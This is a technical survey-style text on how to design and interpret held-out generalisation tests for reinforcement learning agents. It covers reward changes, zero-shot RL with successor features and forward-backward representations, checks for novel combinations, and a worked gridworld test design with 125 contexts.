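Success rates run from 0 to 1. Z_final is the average success rate after the change, adjusted towards the average before it, and Z_end is the success rate at the end. T_rec is the time to recover to a chosen target, here 0.9, H_post is the number of episodes after the change, and Δ_rec is the improvement from the lowest point to the end. For DQN with the shifted view, the averages are Z_final = 0.644, Z_end = 0.612, T_rec = 127.6, H_post = 150 and Δ_rec = 0.444. The score's numerator is 0.628 and its denominator is 1.184, which gives 0.53.

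Which algorithm ranks first can depend on the measure. After the change in policy implementation, DQN had the highest average success rate, but PPO had the highest adaptation score, at 0.777 compared with 0.756. By the end, PPO's success rate was 83% and DQN's was 77%.

One of their measurements should come closer to a zero-shot result, because it compares success just before the change with success in the first episode after it. But the success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 0.02, and even complete failure in the first episode would look like a small drop. The recorded effects range from −0.020 to 0.004. A zero-shot result would require stopping the learning at episode 250 and running many test episodes with each change.

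## Results when goals change or familiar factors are recombined

Reward changes are harder to test than changes in appearance or physics because the agent needs some information about its new goal. Kirk and colleagues asked for more benchmarks that include reward changes. They also pointed out that in seeded environments such as Procgen, it is difficult to check whether a combination of familiar factors is new. Later work has done a lot on new rewards, though often under different rules from theirs, and has made less progress on new combinations.

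### What a goal test holds out

Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, includes both narrow and broad tests of "new goals". Its ML1 tests vary hidden details of a single skill, such as the target's position. This is interpolation if the training and test details come from the same range. Its ML45 test trains an agent on 45 tasks and tests it on five others, which is extrapolation on an unordered factor, the type of task. Kirk and colleagues list Meta-World under both reward and initial state, so a failure on a new task isn't necessarily due to the new reward.

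In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) evaluated the MetaBFM method on both kinds of test and several others. The agent can run in two modes. In reward-following mode, it relies on what it learned from the training rewards. In inference mode, it estimates the new reward function from the rewards it has received so far, then picks a matching behaviour from a repertoire it learned without the training rewards. The agent can use several episodes in each test environment, so these tests aren't zero-shot by Kirk and colleagues' rule.

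MetaBFM was nearly perfect on six ML1 tasks. The table shows results for less familiar goals. The fourth column covers reward-following mode or ordinary meta-reinforcement learning, which also depends on the training rewards.

| Test | Training rewards | New rewards | Relying on training rewards | Inferring the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind: reach a hidden goal despite wind | Goals in three quadrants | Goals in the fourth quadrant | Much worse than inference | Improves for more than 20 episodes |
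| Walker: control a two-legged robot | Walk forward | Walk backward, crouch, crouch-walk | Doesn't follow the new reward | Keeps improving well beyond two episodes |
| Meta-World ML45 | 45 tasks | Five other tasks | Fails | Fails |
| Meta-World with an added goal | 45 tasks | Reach a hidden target | Near chance | Keeps improving well beyond two episodes |

The Walker test also used new robot bodies and ground friction. Ordinary meta-reinforcement learning still did well on forward walking with the new bodies, so the bodies alone can't explain why it failed on the other rewards.

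The two Meta-World rows are harder to reconcile, because both are extrapolation to a new type of task. The results probably differ because the rewards require different behaviour. Grigsby and colleagues took the hidden targets from places that agents had visited while exploring, so the agent already knew how to reach them. The five held-out tasks probably required skills it had never learned. Neither the component label nor the relation label shows whether an agent already has the behaviour that a new reward requires.

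The Wind test also shows that the relation between training and test goals can depend on how we describe a goal. Grigsby and colleagues call the fourth quadrant, the upper left, out of distribution. If we describe a goal by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, the test goals are a new combination, because the agent has trained on goals to the left of the start and on goals above it, but never on goals that are both. If we describe a goal by direction and distance, the test directions fall in a gap between training directions. Neither description makes the test extrapolation in the sense of going beyond every training value.

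Success with new levels doesn't guarantee success with new rewards either. Kirk and colleagues report that a version of MuZero, which plans with a learned model, did much better than earlier methods on Procgen, but that its results on Meta-World were less impressive.

When goals are expressed in words or logical formulas, it is easier to control how test goals relate to training goals. *SpecRLBench* (2026) tests agents on unseen task specifications. A specification might combine basic statements, called atomic propositions, into an instruction such as "reach the red zone and avoid the blue one". An unseen specification made of familiar propositions is a new combination in the reward, while an unseen proposition is extrapolation. *SpecRLBench* lists adapting to unseen propositions and performing reliably and efficiently on unseen specifications as underexplored problems.

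XLand, a 3D environment with goals stated in language, can vary all four components. Testers can therefore learn little about the effect of changing the reward alone from a score on its held-out goals, unless they keep the rest of the environment the same.

### How an agent can prepare for any reward

Zero-shot RL aims to prepare an agent for rewards that nobody has specified yet. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard set-up, in which the agent first learns from a fixed collection of recordings without rewards. It then receives a reward function and must produce a policy without further learning or planning.

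The basic idea is to learn where each policy leads and add the rewards later. For a given policy, let M(s) be the expected number of visits to square s, where each visit counts for less by a factor γ for every move before it. The expected discounted return for any reward function r is then

Q = Σ_s M(s) r(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a policy takes the gridworld robot through squares A, B and C, where the episode ends. The values of M for these squares are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If reaching C earns 1, the return is 0.81. If a new task adds a penalty of 0.5 for entering B, the return falls to 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36. We can calculate this without any new experience. A detour that avoids B and reaches C on the fourth move has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the robot should now take the detour.

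Storing M for every possible policy would be impractical in a large environment. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) compares two ways to compress the problem. Successor features describe each state by a short list of numbers, φ(s), and approximate the reward by a weighted sum of those numbers, φ(s)·z. The agent trains a policy for many different weights z. When given a new reward, it finds the weights that fit best and uses the corresponding policy. Forward-backward representations (FB) learn the state description and the policies' long-term effects together.

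Touati and colleagues give an example in which two features are enough for many goals. On a ring of n squares, where an agent can move left or right, it can learn to reach any square using

φ(s) = (cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n))

With eight squares, the best fit to a reward of 1 at square g and 0 elsewhere is 0.25 cos(2π(s − g)/8). This approximates the reward poorly, since its value at the goal is 0.25 instead of 1. But it is highest at the goal and falls steadily on both sides, so it still leads the agent there.

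A square's plain coordinates work much worse as features. A reward of the form ax + by can make an edge or a corner the best place for the gridworld robot, but not a square in the middle. The choice of features therefore limits which new goals an agent can pursue.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the usual method of inferring a task minimises the error in the reward over all recorded states, which doesn't necessarily select the best policy available. For example, the fitted reward could be accurate in most states but wrong in the few that matter for the task.

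### Scores on rewards the agent never trained on

Touati and colleagues tested FB and ten versions of successor features on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. One task was to reach 20 goals in a maze. In the others, a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot had to do things such as stand, run, flip or jump. The researchers repeated the tests with up to three sets of recordings and ten random seeds.

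FB did best, averaging 81% of the score of TD3, an ordinary algorithm trained on the same recordings with the task's rewards added. With the best set of recordings, FB reached 85%. The second-best method, which used features based on how easily the agent can move between states, averaged 74%.

These percentages aren't success rates, and they can be high even when TD3 does badly. With one set of recordings, TD3 performed poorly on all four tasks for the four-legged robot. Features from an untrained random network also worked surprisingly well for that robot, so its tasks may not be a demanding test of what an agent has learned. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about the ExORL benchmark, which supplied the recordings, and calls for dedicated benchmarks.

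In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) tested seven methods on more tasks. They reimplemented every method because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. Their own method, one-step FB, learns the long-term effects of the policy that made the recordings, then improves on that policy once for each new reward. The first four rows below come from ExORL and show returns. The other six come from OGBench, where the agent must reach goals, and show the percentage of successful attempts.

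| Environment | FB | One-step FB | Best of the other five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco robot arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Large ant maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Scene with several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Single cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
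| Scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

No method averaged more than 34% in any OGBench environment. An agent that performs well when given a new reward for running or standing may therefore still be poor at reaching a particular goal. Zheng and colleagues suggest that one-step FB struggles when only the goal state earns a reward, while some other methods explicitly learn each state's distance from a goal. The best method also differs between environments, even though every test changes the same component.

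Zheng and colleagues report that one-step FB scores 1.4 times as high as FB on average, which matches the average of the ten ratios in the table. That average gives more weight to a rise from 2% to 3% on the single cube than to a rise from 271 to 378 on the cheetah, so the separate scores are more informative.

They also show why no compact representation can serve every possible reward. In a finite environment, an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. Our gridworld has 25 squares and four actions, so it would need at least 100. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted return can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Those rewards might not matter in practice, so a compact representation could still perform well on most rewards that people care about. In the ring, for example, two features are enough for a whole family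 of goals.

### Does zero-shot RL fill the reward-only cell?

Di Ventura and colleagues define zero-shot RL over a family of decision processes that have the same states, actions, dynamics and initial-state distribution. Only the reward differs, which is the right component to isolate for studying changes in goals. None of the 55 environments in the 2021 survey varies only the reward. But two problems remain. One concerns what the agent receives before the test, and the other concerns how the new reward relates to the training rewards.

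In 12 of their 13 tasks, Touati and colleagues revealed the goal through 10,000 reward samples, each a state paired with its reward. They call this few-shot and use "truly zero-shot" only when the agent receives the reward function itself, such as a known goal in the maze. Grigsby and colleagues go further, describing zero-shot RL as "by design, unsuited" to the usual zero-shot test, in which an agent must succeed on its first attempt without prior data.

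That seems too strict for tests with an explicit goal, because any fair test of a new reward has to describe the goal somehow. Reward samples are a borderline case, like the recordings of new tools in Jain and colleagues' experiments, because they describe the task but don't let the agent practise it. In some applications, nobody can supply such samples in advance. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) gives the example of direct feedback from a user, where the agent has to act before it can learn what earns a reward. If it needs several episodes to find out, the test is no longer zero-shot by Kirk and colleagues' rule.

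The two fields also place different restrictions on "zero-shot" methods. Kirk and colleagues allow the agent to plan, as MuZero does, whereas Di Ventura and colleagues prohibit planning and extensive computation after the reward is given. Their strictest standard is "instant extraction", where the computation needed to find a policy doesn't grow with the number of behaviours the agent has learned. They accept that some methods widely described as zero-shot fail this standard because they search through learned behaviours.

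The relation between training and test rewards is harder to establish. Of the 16 methods that Di Ventura and colleagues list, 13 do train on rewards, but the method generates these itself and they carry no information about the test tasks. In a conference abstract with the same title, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2026) assume for such methods that every test reward is among those that training could have produced:

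supp(D_test) ⊂ supp(D_train)

Here D_test and D_train are the distributions of test and training rewards, and "supp" means the set of rewards a distribution can produce. If this assumption holds, the test is interpolation in the space of rewards, even though the agent has never practised the named task.

Whether a new reward function counts as interpolation or extrapolation depends on how the method generates its training rewards. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) trains on a mixture of random reward functions, including goals, weighted sums and the outputs of random neural networks. It reports good results on new tasks, but calls the choice of mixture "somewhat ad hoc". If a method trains only on weighted sums of its features, a reward that no weighted sum can match is outside the training range, so we would need to know how well the features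 fit each test reward to classify it.

The distinction also affects which errors we should expect. Di Ventura and colleagues separate errors in representing the reward, learning the long-term effects of policies, and choosing a policy. In a small gridworld with 104 states, they found that different methods made different kinds of error but had similar total error. They expect FB and similar methods to learn policies less accurately for rewards far from those in training, so new tasks may differ in difficulty even when the agent has trained on none of them.

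Success with new rewards also doesn't imply that an agent can handle new environments. Grigsby and colleagues tested this in ColorGrid, where each cell has its own reward and the researchers can rearrange the cells. They held out rewards and layouts separately. Agents that learned without rewards adapted to new rewards in one fixed layout, but their performance collapsed when they trained on several layouts. Ordinary meta-reinforcement learning handled new rewards and layouts, but only after training on many of both.

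A simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded movements showed a milder form of the same problem. Under familiar conditions, the average joint-position error was 132.7 for an agent trained under varied wind and gravity, compared with 117.2 for one trained without this variation. Adding a component that inferred the current conditions reduced the error from varied training to 121.5. Under unfamiliar conditions, varied training reduced the error from 194.7 to 151.6, and the extra component reduced it further to 145.9.

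Zero-shot RL provides many tests in which only the reward changes. In the strictest tests, the agent receives an explicit goal and must succeed on its first attempt. The goal is usually to reach a particular state, and scores on OGBench are low.

### Checking that a combination is new

To test a new combination, researchers have to know what the agent did and didn't encounter in training. In a controllable environment, they can make sure of this in four steps:

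1. List the factors and their possible values.
2. Choose a combination to withhold, and remove every training context that contains it.
3. Check that each value in the combination still appears in other training contexts.
4. Check that the agent couldn't have met the combination in another way, such as through its own actions, recordings or earlier training.

The first three steps are easy for the robot-arm benchmark CompoSuite, because *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* lists its four arms, four objects, four obstacle settings and four objectives. Hussing and colleagues apply a version of the third check in their split with recordings of mixed quality. Each of the 16 elements appears in 19 of the 76 tasks with expert recordings, so the agent has expert examples of every element but not of most combinations.

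A new combination can still be only slightly new. CompoSuite's uniform split holds out 32 of the 256 tasks at random. Any three elements, such as the Panda arm, the plate and the pushing objective, occur together in four tasks. The probability that all four are among the 32 test tasks is

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (256 × 255 × 254 × 253) ≈ 0.0002

There are 256 possible groups of three elements, so in about 95% of random splits the training tasks include all of them. In those splits, the agent has already practised with any three elements of a test task together, and only the full combination of four is new. The success rate therefore doesn't measure whether the agent could combine two elements that it had only encountered separately.

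The robot simulator CausalWorld also lets researchers control individual factors directly, so they could withhold a pair of values there in the same way.

### Learning the parts before combining them

*Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (2023) shows why test sets are worth checking for combinations already seen in training. Its agents follow instructions to navigate to particular objects. Some combinations in the final test environment had appeared in an earlier training stage, so the researchers scored these separately from the unseen ones.

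The best agents first learned individual concepts and then learned to combine them. They earned an average reward of 5.5 on both familiar and unseen combinations, without any practice in the final environment. Agents that learned only the concepts or only the combinations didn't match them, even when the combination-only agents had as many training episodes on the combination task as the best agents.

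The equal scores suggest that new combinations were no harder than familiar ones for the best agents. From a single average, we couldn't have ruled out that most of the success came from familiar combinations. The new object changes the initial state and the new instruction changes the reward, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of either component.

The order of training seems to matter here, but the evidence comes from one family of navigation tasks and doesn't show that every agent needs to learn concepts separately. An agent that trains on enough combinations might learn the same concepts from them, and the number it needs could be very different in a robot-arm task.

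### Language models and uncertain novelty

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compares two ways to train language models to combine familiar parts. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the correct output word by word, while their reinforcement learning method rewards the model for its final output. Fu and Liu tested two rewards, a simple one for a correct answer and one that also gave feedback on how the model had combined the parts.

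Reinforcement learning generalised better than supervised learning on several benchmarks, particularly for more complex types of combination. Fu and Liu found that the supervised models tended to overfit to combinations common in training. This is a reason to report how often each combination occurs as well as whether it occurs, since two training sets can cover the same combinations but lead to very different behaviour.

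These tests correspond to the new-combination column, but which component changes is less clear than in a robot simulator. If we treat the prompt as the initial state, a new prompt changes the initial state and also the reward, because a different answer is now correct. We therefore can't tell from an improvement whether the model has become better at understanding new requests or at producing new kinds of answer.

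Pretraining also makes it uncertain whether a combination is really unseen. A researcher can remove the combination from the fine-tuning examples, but the pretraining text may still contain it, or a close paraphrase that a search for the exact words would miss. The split therefore guarantees only that the combination is new to fine-tuning.

A comparison between training methods can still be fair if both start from the same pretrained model, because any earlier exposure is the same for both. The result can support a claim that reinforcement learning makes better use of what the model learned in pretraining, but it is weaker evidence that the model can produce a combination that was never in its training data. Testing the model before fine-tuning would help show how much it could already do, although a low score wouldn't prove that the combination was absent from pretraining.

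Agents that learn from recordings without rewards raise a similar problem, because a test with a new reward may call for behaviour that the recordings already contain. For example, a walker may never have received a reward for crouching, but its recordings could include many crouches. Touati and colleagues accept that their methods can't handle tasks too different from the recorded behaviour.

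## Designing a held-out test and stating what it shows

A held-out test is much easier to interpret if the tester chooses the training and test contexts with a particular claim in mind. Most of these choices have to come before training, because nobody can later work out which test values were new to an agent that trained on an unrecorded mixture of contexts. One workable order is:

1. Name the difference between training and deployment that matters most. A warehouse robot, for example, might have to work at a site with slippery floors.
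2. Choose the factors that represent this difference and label the component that each one alters. Write down what the state includes, and check that the agent can see or work out what it needs to act well.
3. Choose the training values of each factor. Decide whether every combination of those values may appear in training, or whether to link some factors.
4. Choose the relation to test: interpolation, a new combination or extrapolation.
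5. Fix the number of training contexts and the amount of training.
6. Test the trained agent in an unchanged reference condition, using the same number of episodes and the same way of selecting actions as in the other tests.
7. Report the average return for each group of contexts, with the generalisation gap beside it.

Kirk and colleagues also warn against testing on a single context, because researchers may end up with an algorithm that suits only that context.

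### A design with 125 contexts

Suppose we expect the gridworld robot to face new levels of friction, new flag positions and new colours. The robot always starts in the middle of the left column and has six moves. We express friction as a slip rate, the chance that a move carries the robot a second square. Walls stop a slide, and the robot has to stop on the flag to earn its reward. Friction, flag position and colour each have five values, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 contexts.

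| Factor | Component | Training values | New values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip rate | Dynamics | 10%, 20%, 30% | 0%, 40% |
| Flag's row | Reward | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Floor colour | Observation | White, blue, green | Red, yellow |

The training values allow 27 contexts. Of the other 98, 54 have one new value, 36 have two and eight have three.

To test new combinations of familiar values, we hold out nine of the 27 from training. The table shows which colour we withhold for each pairing of slip rate and flag row. The colours form a Latin square, so each appears once in every row and column of the table.

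| Slip rate | Flag in row 2 | Flag in row 3 | Flag in row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | White | Green | Blue |
| 20% | Green | Blue | White |
| 30% | Blue | White | Green |

For example, the robot trains on blue and green floors but never on a white one when the slip rate is 10% and the flag is in row 2. Each value appears six times in the 18 remaining training contexts, and each pair of values appears twice, so only the complete triples are new in the test. If we held out nine contexts at random, training would lose about 0.8 of the 27 pairs on average, and the test could mix new pairs with new triples.

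| Group | Contexts | Claim that a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training contexts | 18 | The robot has learned the task where it practised |
| New triples of familiar values | 9 | It can handle new combinations if it has practised every pair |
| New slip rate only | 18 | It can handle slip rates of 0% and 40% |
| New flag row only | 18 | It can reach flags in rows 1 and 5 |
| New colour only | 18 | It can do the task on red and yellow floors |
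| Two new values | 36 | It can handle two of these changes together |
| Three new values | 8 | It can handle all three changes together |

The test supports narrower claims than the number of contexts might suggest. The 18 new-colour contexts contain only two new colours, so they are weak evidence about colours in general. The two new slip rates need separate scores, since success on a perfectly dry floor could hide failures at 40%. The 36 contexts with two new values should also be scored in three groups of 12, one for each pair of factors.

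The new triples are a mild test. To test a new pair, we could withhold all three contexts that combine a 30% slip rate with a blue floor. Each of those values would still appear in six of the 24 training contexts. We could also choose different training values to change how the test values relate to them. If the robot trained with flags in rows 1, 3 and 5, rows 2 and 4 would test interpolation between the training rows.

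Kirk and colleagues recommend measuring how performance depends on the number of training contexts, because new contexts may be hard to obtain outside a simulator. We can do this here without changing the training ranges. The 18 contexts divide into two more Latin squares of nine, each containing every value three times and every pair once. We could train some agents on nine contexts and others on all 18, for the same total number of steps, and compare them on the same test contexts.

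### Low scores that look like robustness

A robot that ignores the flag and drives straight across the grid succeeds whenever the flag is in row 3. That happens in a third of the training contexts, a third of the new-colour contexts and none of the new-row contexts. Its generalisation gap is therefore zero for colour and 33 percentage points for flag row, although it ignores both. A 33% success rate on red and yellow floors would be no evidence of robustness, but we might not realise this without also testing a simple policy.

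In *CoinRun*, for example, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end collected 59.13% of coins placed at random. A baseline agent collected 55.50%, and the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the result doesn't necessarily show partial success.

Agents that perform poorly can also look stable as a change becomes more severe. In RL-ViGen's robot-arm tasks, DrQ-v2's return fell only from 48 to 45 between the easy and hard visual tests, but it had already lost about 90% of its training return in the easy test. Wibowo and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the robot-hand tasks as "persistent poor performance rather than robustness".

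### Test contexts that are harder in themselves

A score can also fall because the test contexts would be difficult even for an agent that had trained in them. It isn't always obvious which contexts are harder. Flags in rows 1 and 5 are farther from the start than any flag in training, but a perfect robot always reaches them within six moves because the wall stops it from overshooting. If the flag is in row 2 and the slip rate is 40%, even a perfect robot succeeds only about 92% of the time, because it may slide past the row and have to come back.

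*Contextualize Me* trains a specialist agent in each context as a reference for what is achievable there. The optimality gap is the difference between the specialist's return and the general agent's return. If the specialist does well at a 40% slip rate and the general agent doesn't, the difficulty of that context alone can't explain the general agent's failure.

Specialists are an imperfect reference, because an agent can fail to learn an easy task, as seems to have happened in Amidar with fewer enemies. Training them also takes a lot of computing time. In the gridworld, the floor's colour doesn't affect what a perfect robot can achieve, so 25 specialists would be enough, one for each pairing of slip rate and flag row.

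### Links that nobody intended

Factors can become linked by accident, especially when training data come from several places. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a robot policy on two sets of demonstrations, one pairing viewpoint A with instruction C and the other pairing viewpoint B with instruction D. When the robot received instruction D with viewpoint A, it carried out instruction C. This policy learned by imitation, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning could exploit the same kind of link.

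Xing and colleagues measure the strength of a link with normalised mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)]

H(u) is the uncertainty about factor u, measured in bits, and I(u, v) is how much knowing one factor reduces the uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other, as in the experiment with two viewpoints.

Suppose instead that each set of demonstrations had its own four viewpoints and four instructions, in every combination. Each factor would then have eight equally common values, so H would be 3 bits for each. The viewpoint would still reveal which set an episode came from, which is 1 bit of information, so the result would be 2/(3 + 3) = 1/3. The extra variety weakens the link between viewpoint and instruction but doesn't remove it. The researchers could remove it by using the same viewpoints equally often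 in both sets.

A tester can calculate this measure for every pair of factors in the training set, but that isn't always enough. The measure is 0 for every pair in our 18 training contexts, yet a robot that sees the floor's colour and the flag's row could still learn to rule out one of the three slip rates. In the nine held-out contexts, the slip rate is always the one it would have ruled out. Withholding any combination creates some link of this kind, so testers should publish the full list of training contexts.

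### Tuning on the test contexts

If researchers keep the learning rates, network sizes and other settings that do best on the test contexts, the final score will tend to be too high.

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) measured a similar effect with random seeds. An automatic tuner chose settings for PPO on Acrobot, and the best settings were then tested on seeds the tuner hadn't used. On a scale where lower is better, the average was 71 in tuning and 341 on the new seeds. Tuning on five seeds instead of one didn't solve the problem, as the averages were 79 and 465. With random search and one tuning seed, the average rose less, from 78 to 137. Choosing settings by their test scores creates the same risk when the test changes friction or colour instead of seeds.

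Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning in the training setting, reporting which seeds were used for tuning and which for testing, and giving every method the same tuning budget. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests setting some environments aside until the algorithm's settings are final. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends separate sets of conditions for training, validation and the final test.

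In the gridworld, we could tune without using any of the 107 test contexts. We would train on two of the three familiar colours, validate on the third, then repeat with each of the other colours left out. After choosing the settings that worked best on average, we would train new agents on all 18 contexts and run the final test once.

### Averages that hide opposite results

Suppose one robot fails only when the flag's row is new, and another fails only when the floor's colour is new. Each fails in 50 of the 107 test contexts, so both have an average success rate of 53%. Someone who saw only this average couldn't tell which robot to use in a building where the floor is a new colour.

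The average also depends on how many contexts are in each group. A robot that failed on all nine new triples but succeeded in every other test context would score 92%, and a reader might conclude that it had no serious weakness.

Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting several test sets separately. They suggest radar plots, which have one axis for each kind of test. A table is less striking but has room for the number of contexts in each group and the scores of the reference policies.

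### Adding control to seeded environments

A seed alone doesn't give the tester enough control for a design like this, so Kirk and colleagues recommend combining seeded generation with controllable factors. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) adds such control to Procgen by exposing more than 200 parameters across its 16 games. Depending on the game, researchers can set the agent's speed, the map size, the number of sections in a level or the rewards. They can also record each episode's parameters and later group the results by them. Each game step takes only about 10% longer than in the original.

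In the game Ninja, for example, a researcher could train an agent on levels with two to four sections and test it on levels with six, using many seeds for each length. The test should also include new levels with two to four sections. The drop in performance from the training levels to new levels of the same lengths would show how much the agent depended on memorising particular levels, and any further drop on the six-section levels would show the effect of length. Longer levels may be harder in themselves, so comparing the agent with a specialist would still be useful.

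Tan and colleagues found that some levels in Procgen's built-in "easy" mode are harder than some in its "hard" mode, so these modes are a poor substitute for setting parameters directly in C-Procgen. But they acknowledge that C-Procgen has no standard evaluation protocol and that its flexibility could make results hard to compare across studies. Researchers who use it therefore need to publish their parameter settings as well as their seeds.

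### Reporting the result

Wibowo and colleagues set out five steps for applying their classification and reporting the results:

1. State when the change happens and whether the agent continues to learn afterwards.
2. Identify every component in which the change originates.
3. Describe how the environment implements the change, including its timing and size, and include a reference condition without the change.
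4. Measure performance. For a test of generalisation, the agent must not learn any further.
5. Report the average and the variation across independent training runs, and limit the conclusions to the timings, components and changes tested.

These steps are sound, but they don't explicitly require a description of how the training and test contexts are related. A report on a held-out test should therefore also include the training values of every factor, any links between them, and the number of training contexts.

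Suppose the gridworld robots succeed in 90% of episodes in the training contexts and 85% in the new-colour contexts. We could claim that robots trained on white, blue and green floors kept most of their performance on red and yellow ones when the slip rates and flag rows were familiar. We should add that a robot that always drives straight across would succeed in 33% of episodes in both groups. Claiming that the robots are "robust to visual changes" would be too broad, because the lighting and camera angle stayed the same.

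### Narrow tests and broad tests

A narrow test changes one factor, which makes a failure easier to explain. But an agent can pass every narrow test and still fail when several factors change at once. Suppose a robot succeeds every time in training, 80% of the time with a new colour, and 80% with a new slip rate. If the two causes of failure are independent, it should succeed about 64% of the time when both are new. A much lower score would suggest that each change makes the other more harmful, perhaps because the robot can't recover from a slip when it also misreads the picture.

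A broad test can reveal such problems and is usually closer to deployment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises engineers who train agents to control communication networks to hold out whole scenarios, such as days with heavy traffic or failed links, as well as random seeds. If an agent fails on a day with both heavy traffic and failed links, the failure is hard to diagnose. Success is easier to interpret because the agent must have coped with everything that changed that day.

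Broad tests can also be more extreme than deployment. Suppose ten factors each have three training values and two new ones. Of the almost ten million possible contexts, about 95% have at least two new values. Most real sites probably differ from training in fewer ways. For a realistic estimate of performance, testers should sample contexts in proportion to how often they expect each one to occur in deployment, and report rare but dangerous conditions separately.

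Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent should give most weight to a broad test that resembles the intended site. Narrow tests are more useful for improving the agent or comparing training methods, because they help researchers find what went wrong. When there isn't time to test every factor separately, it makes sense to run the broad test first and then use narrow tests to investigate the failures, while reserving new contexts for the final evaluation.
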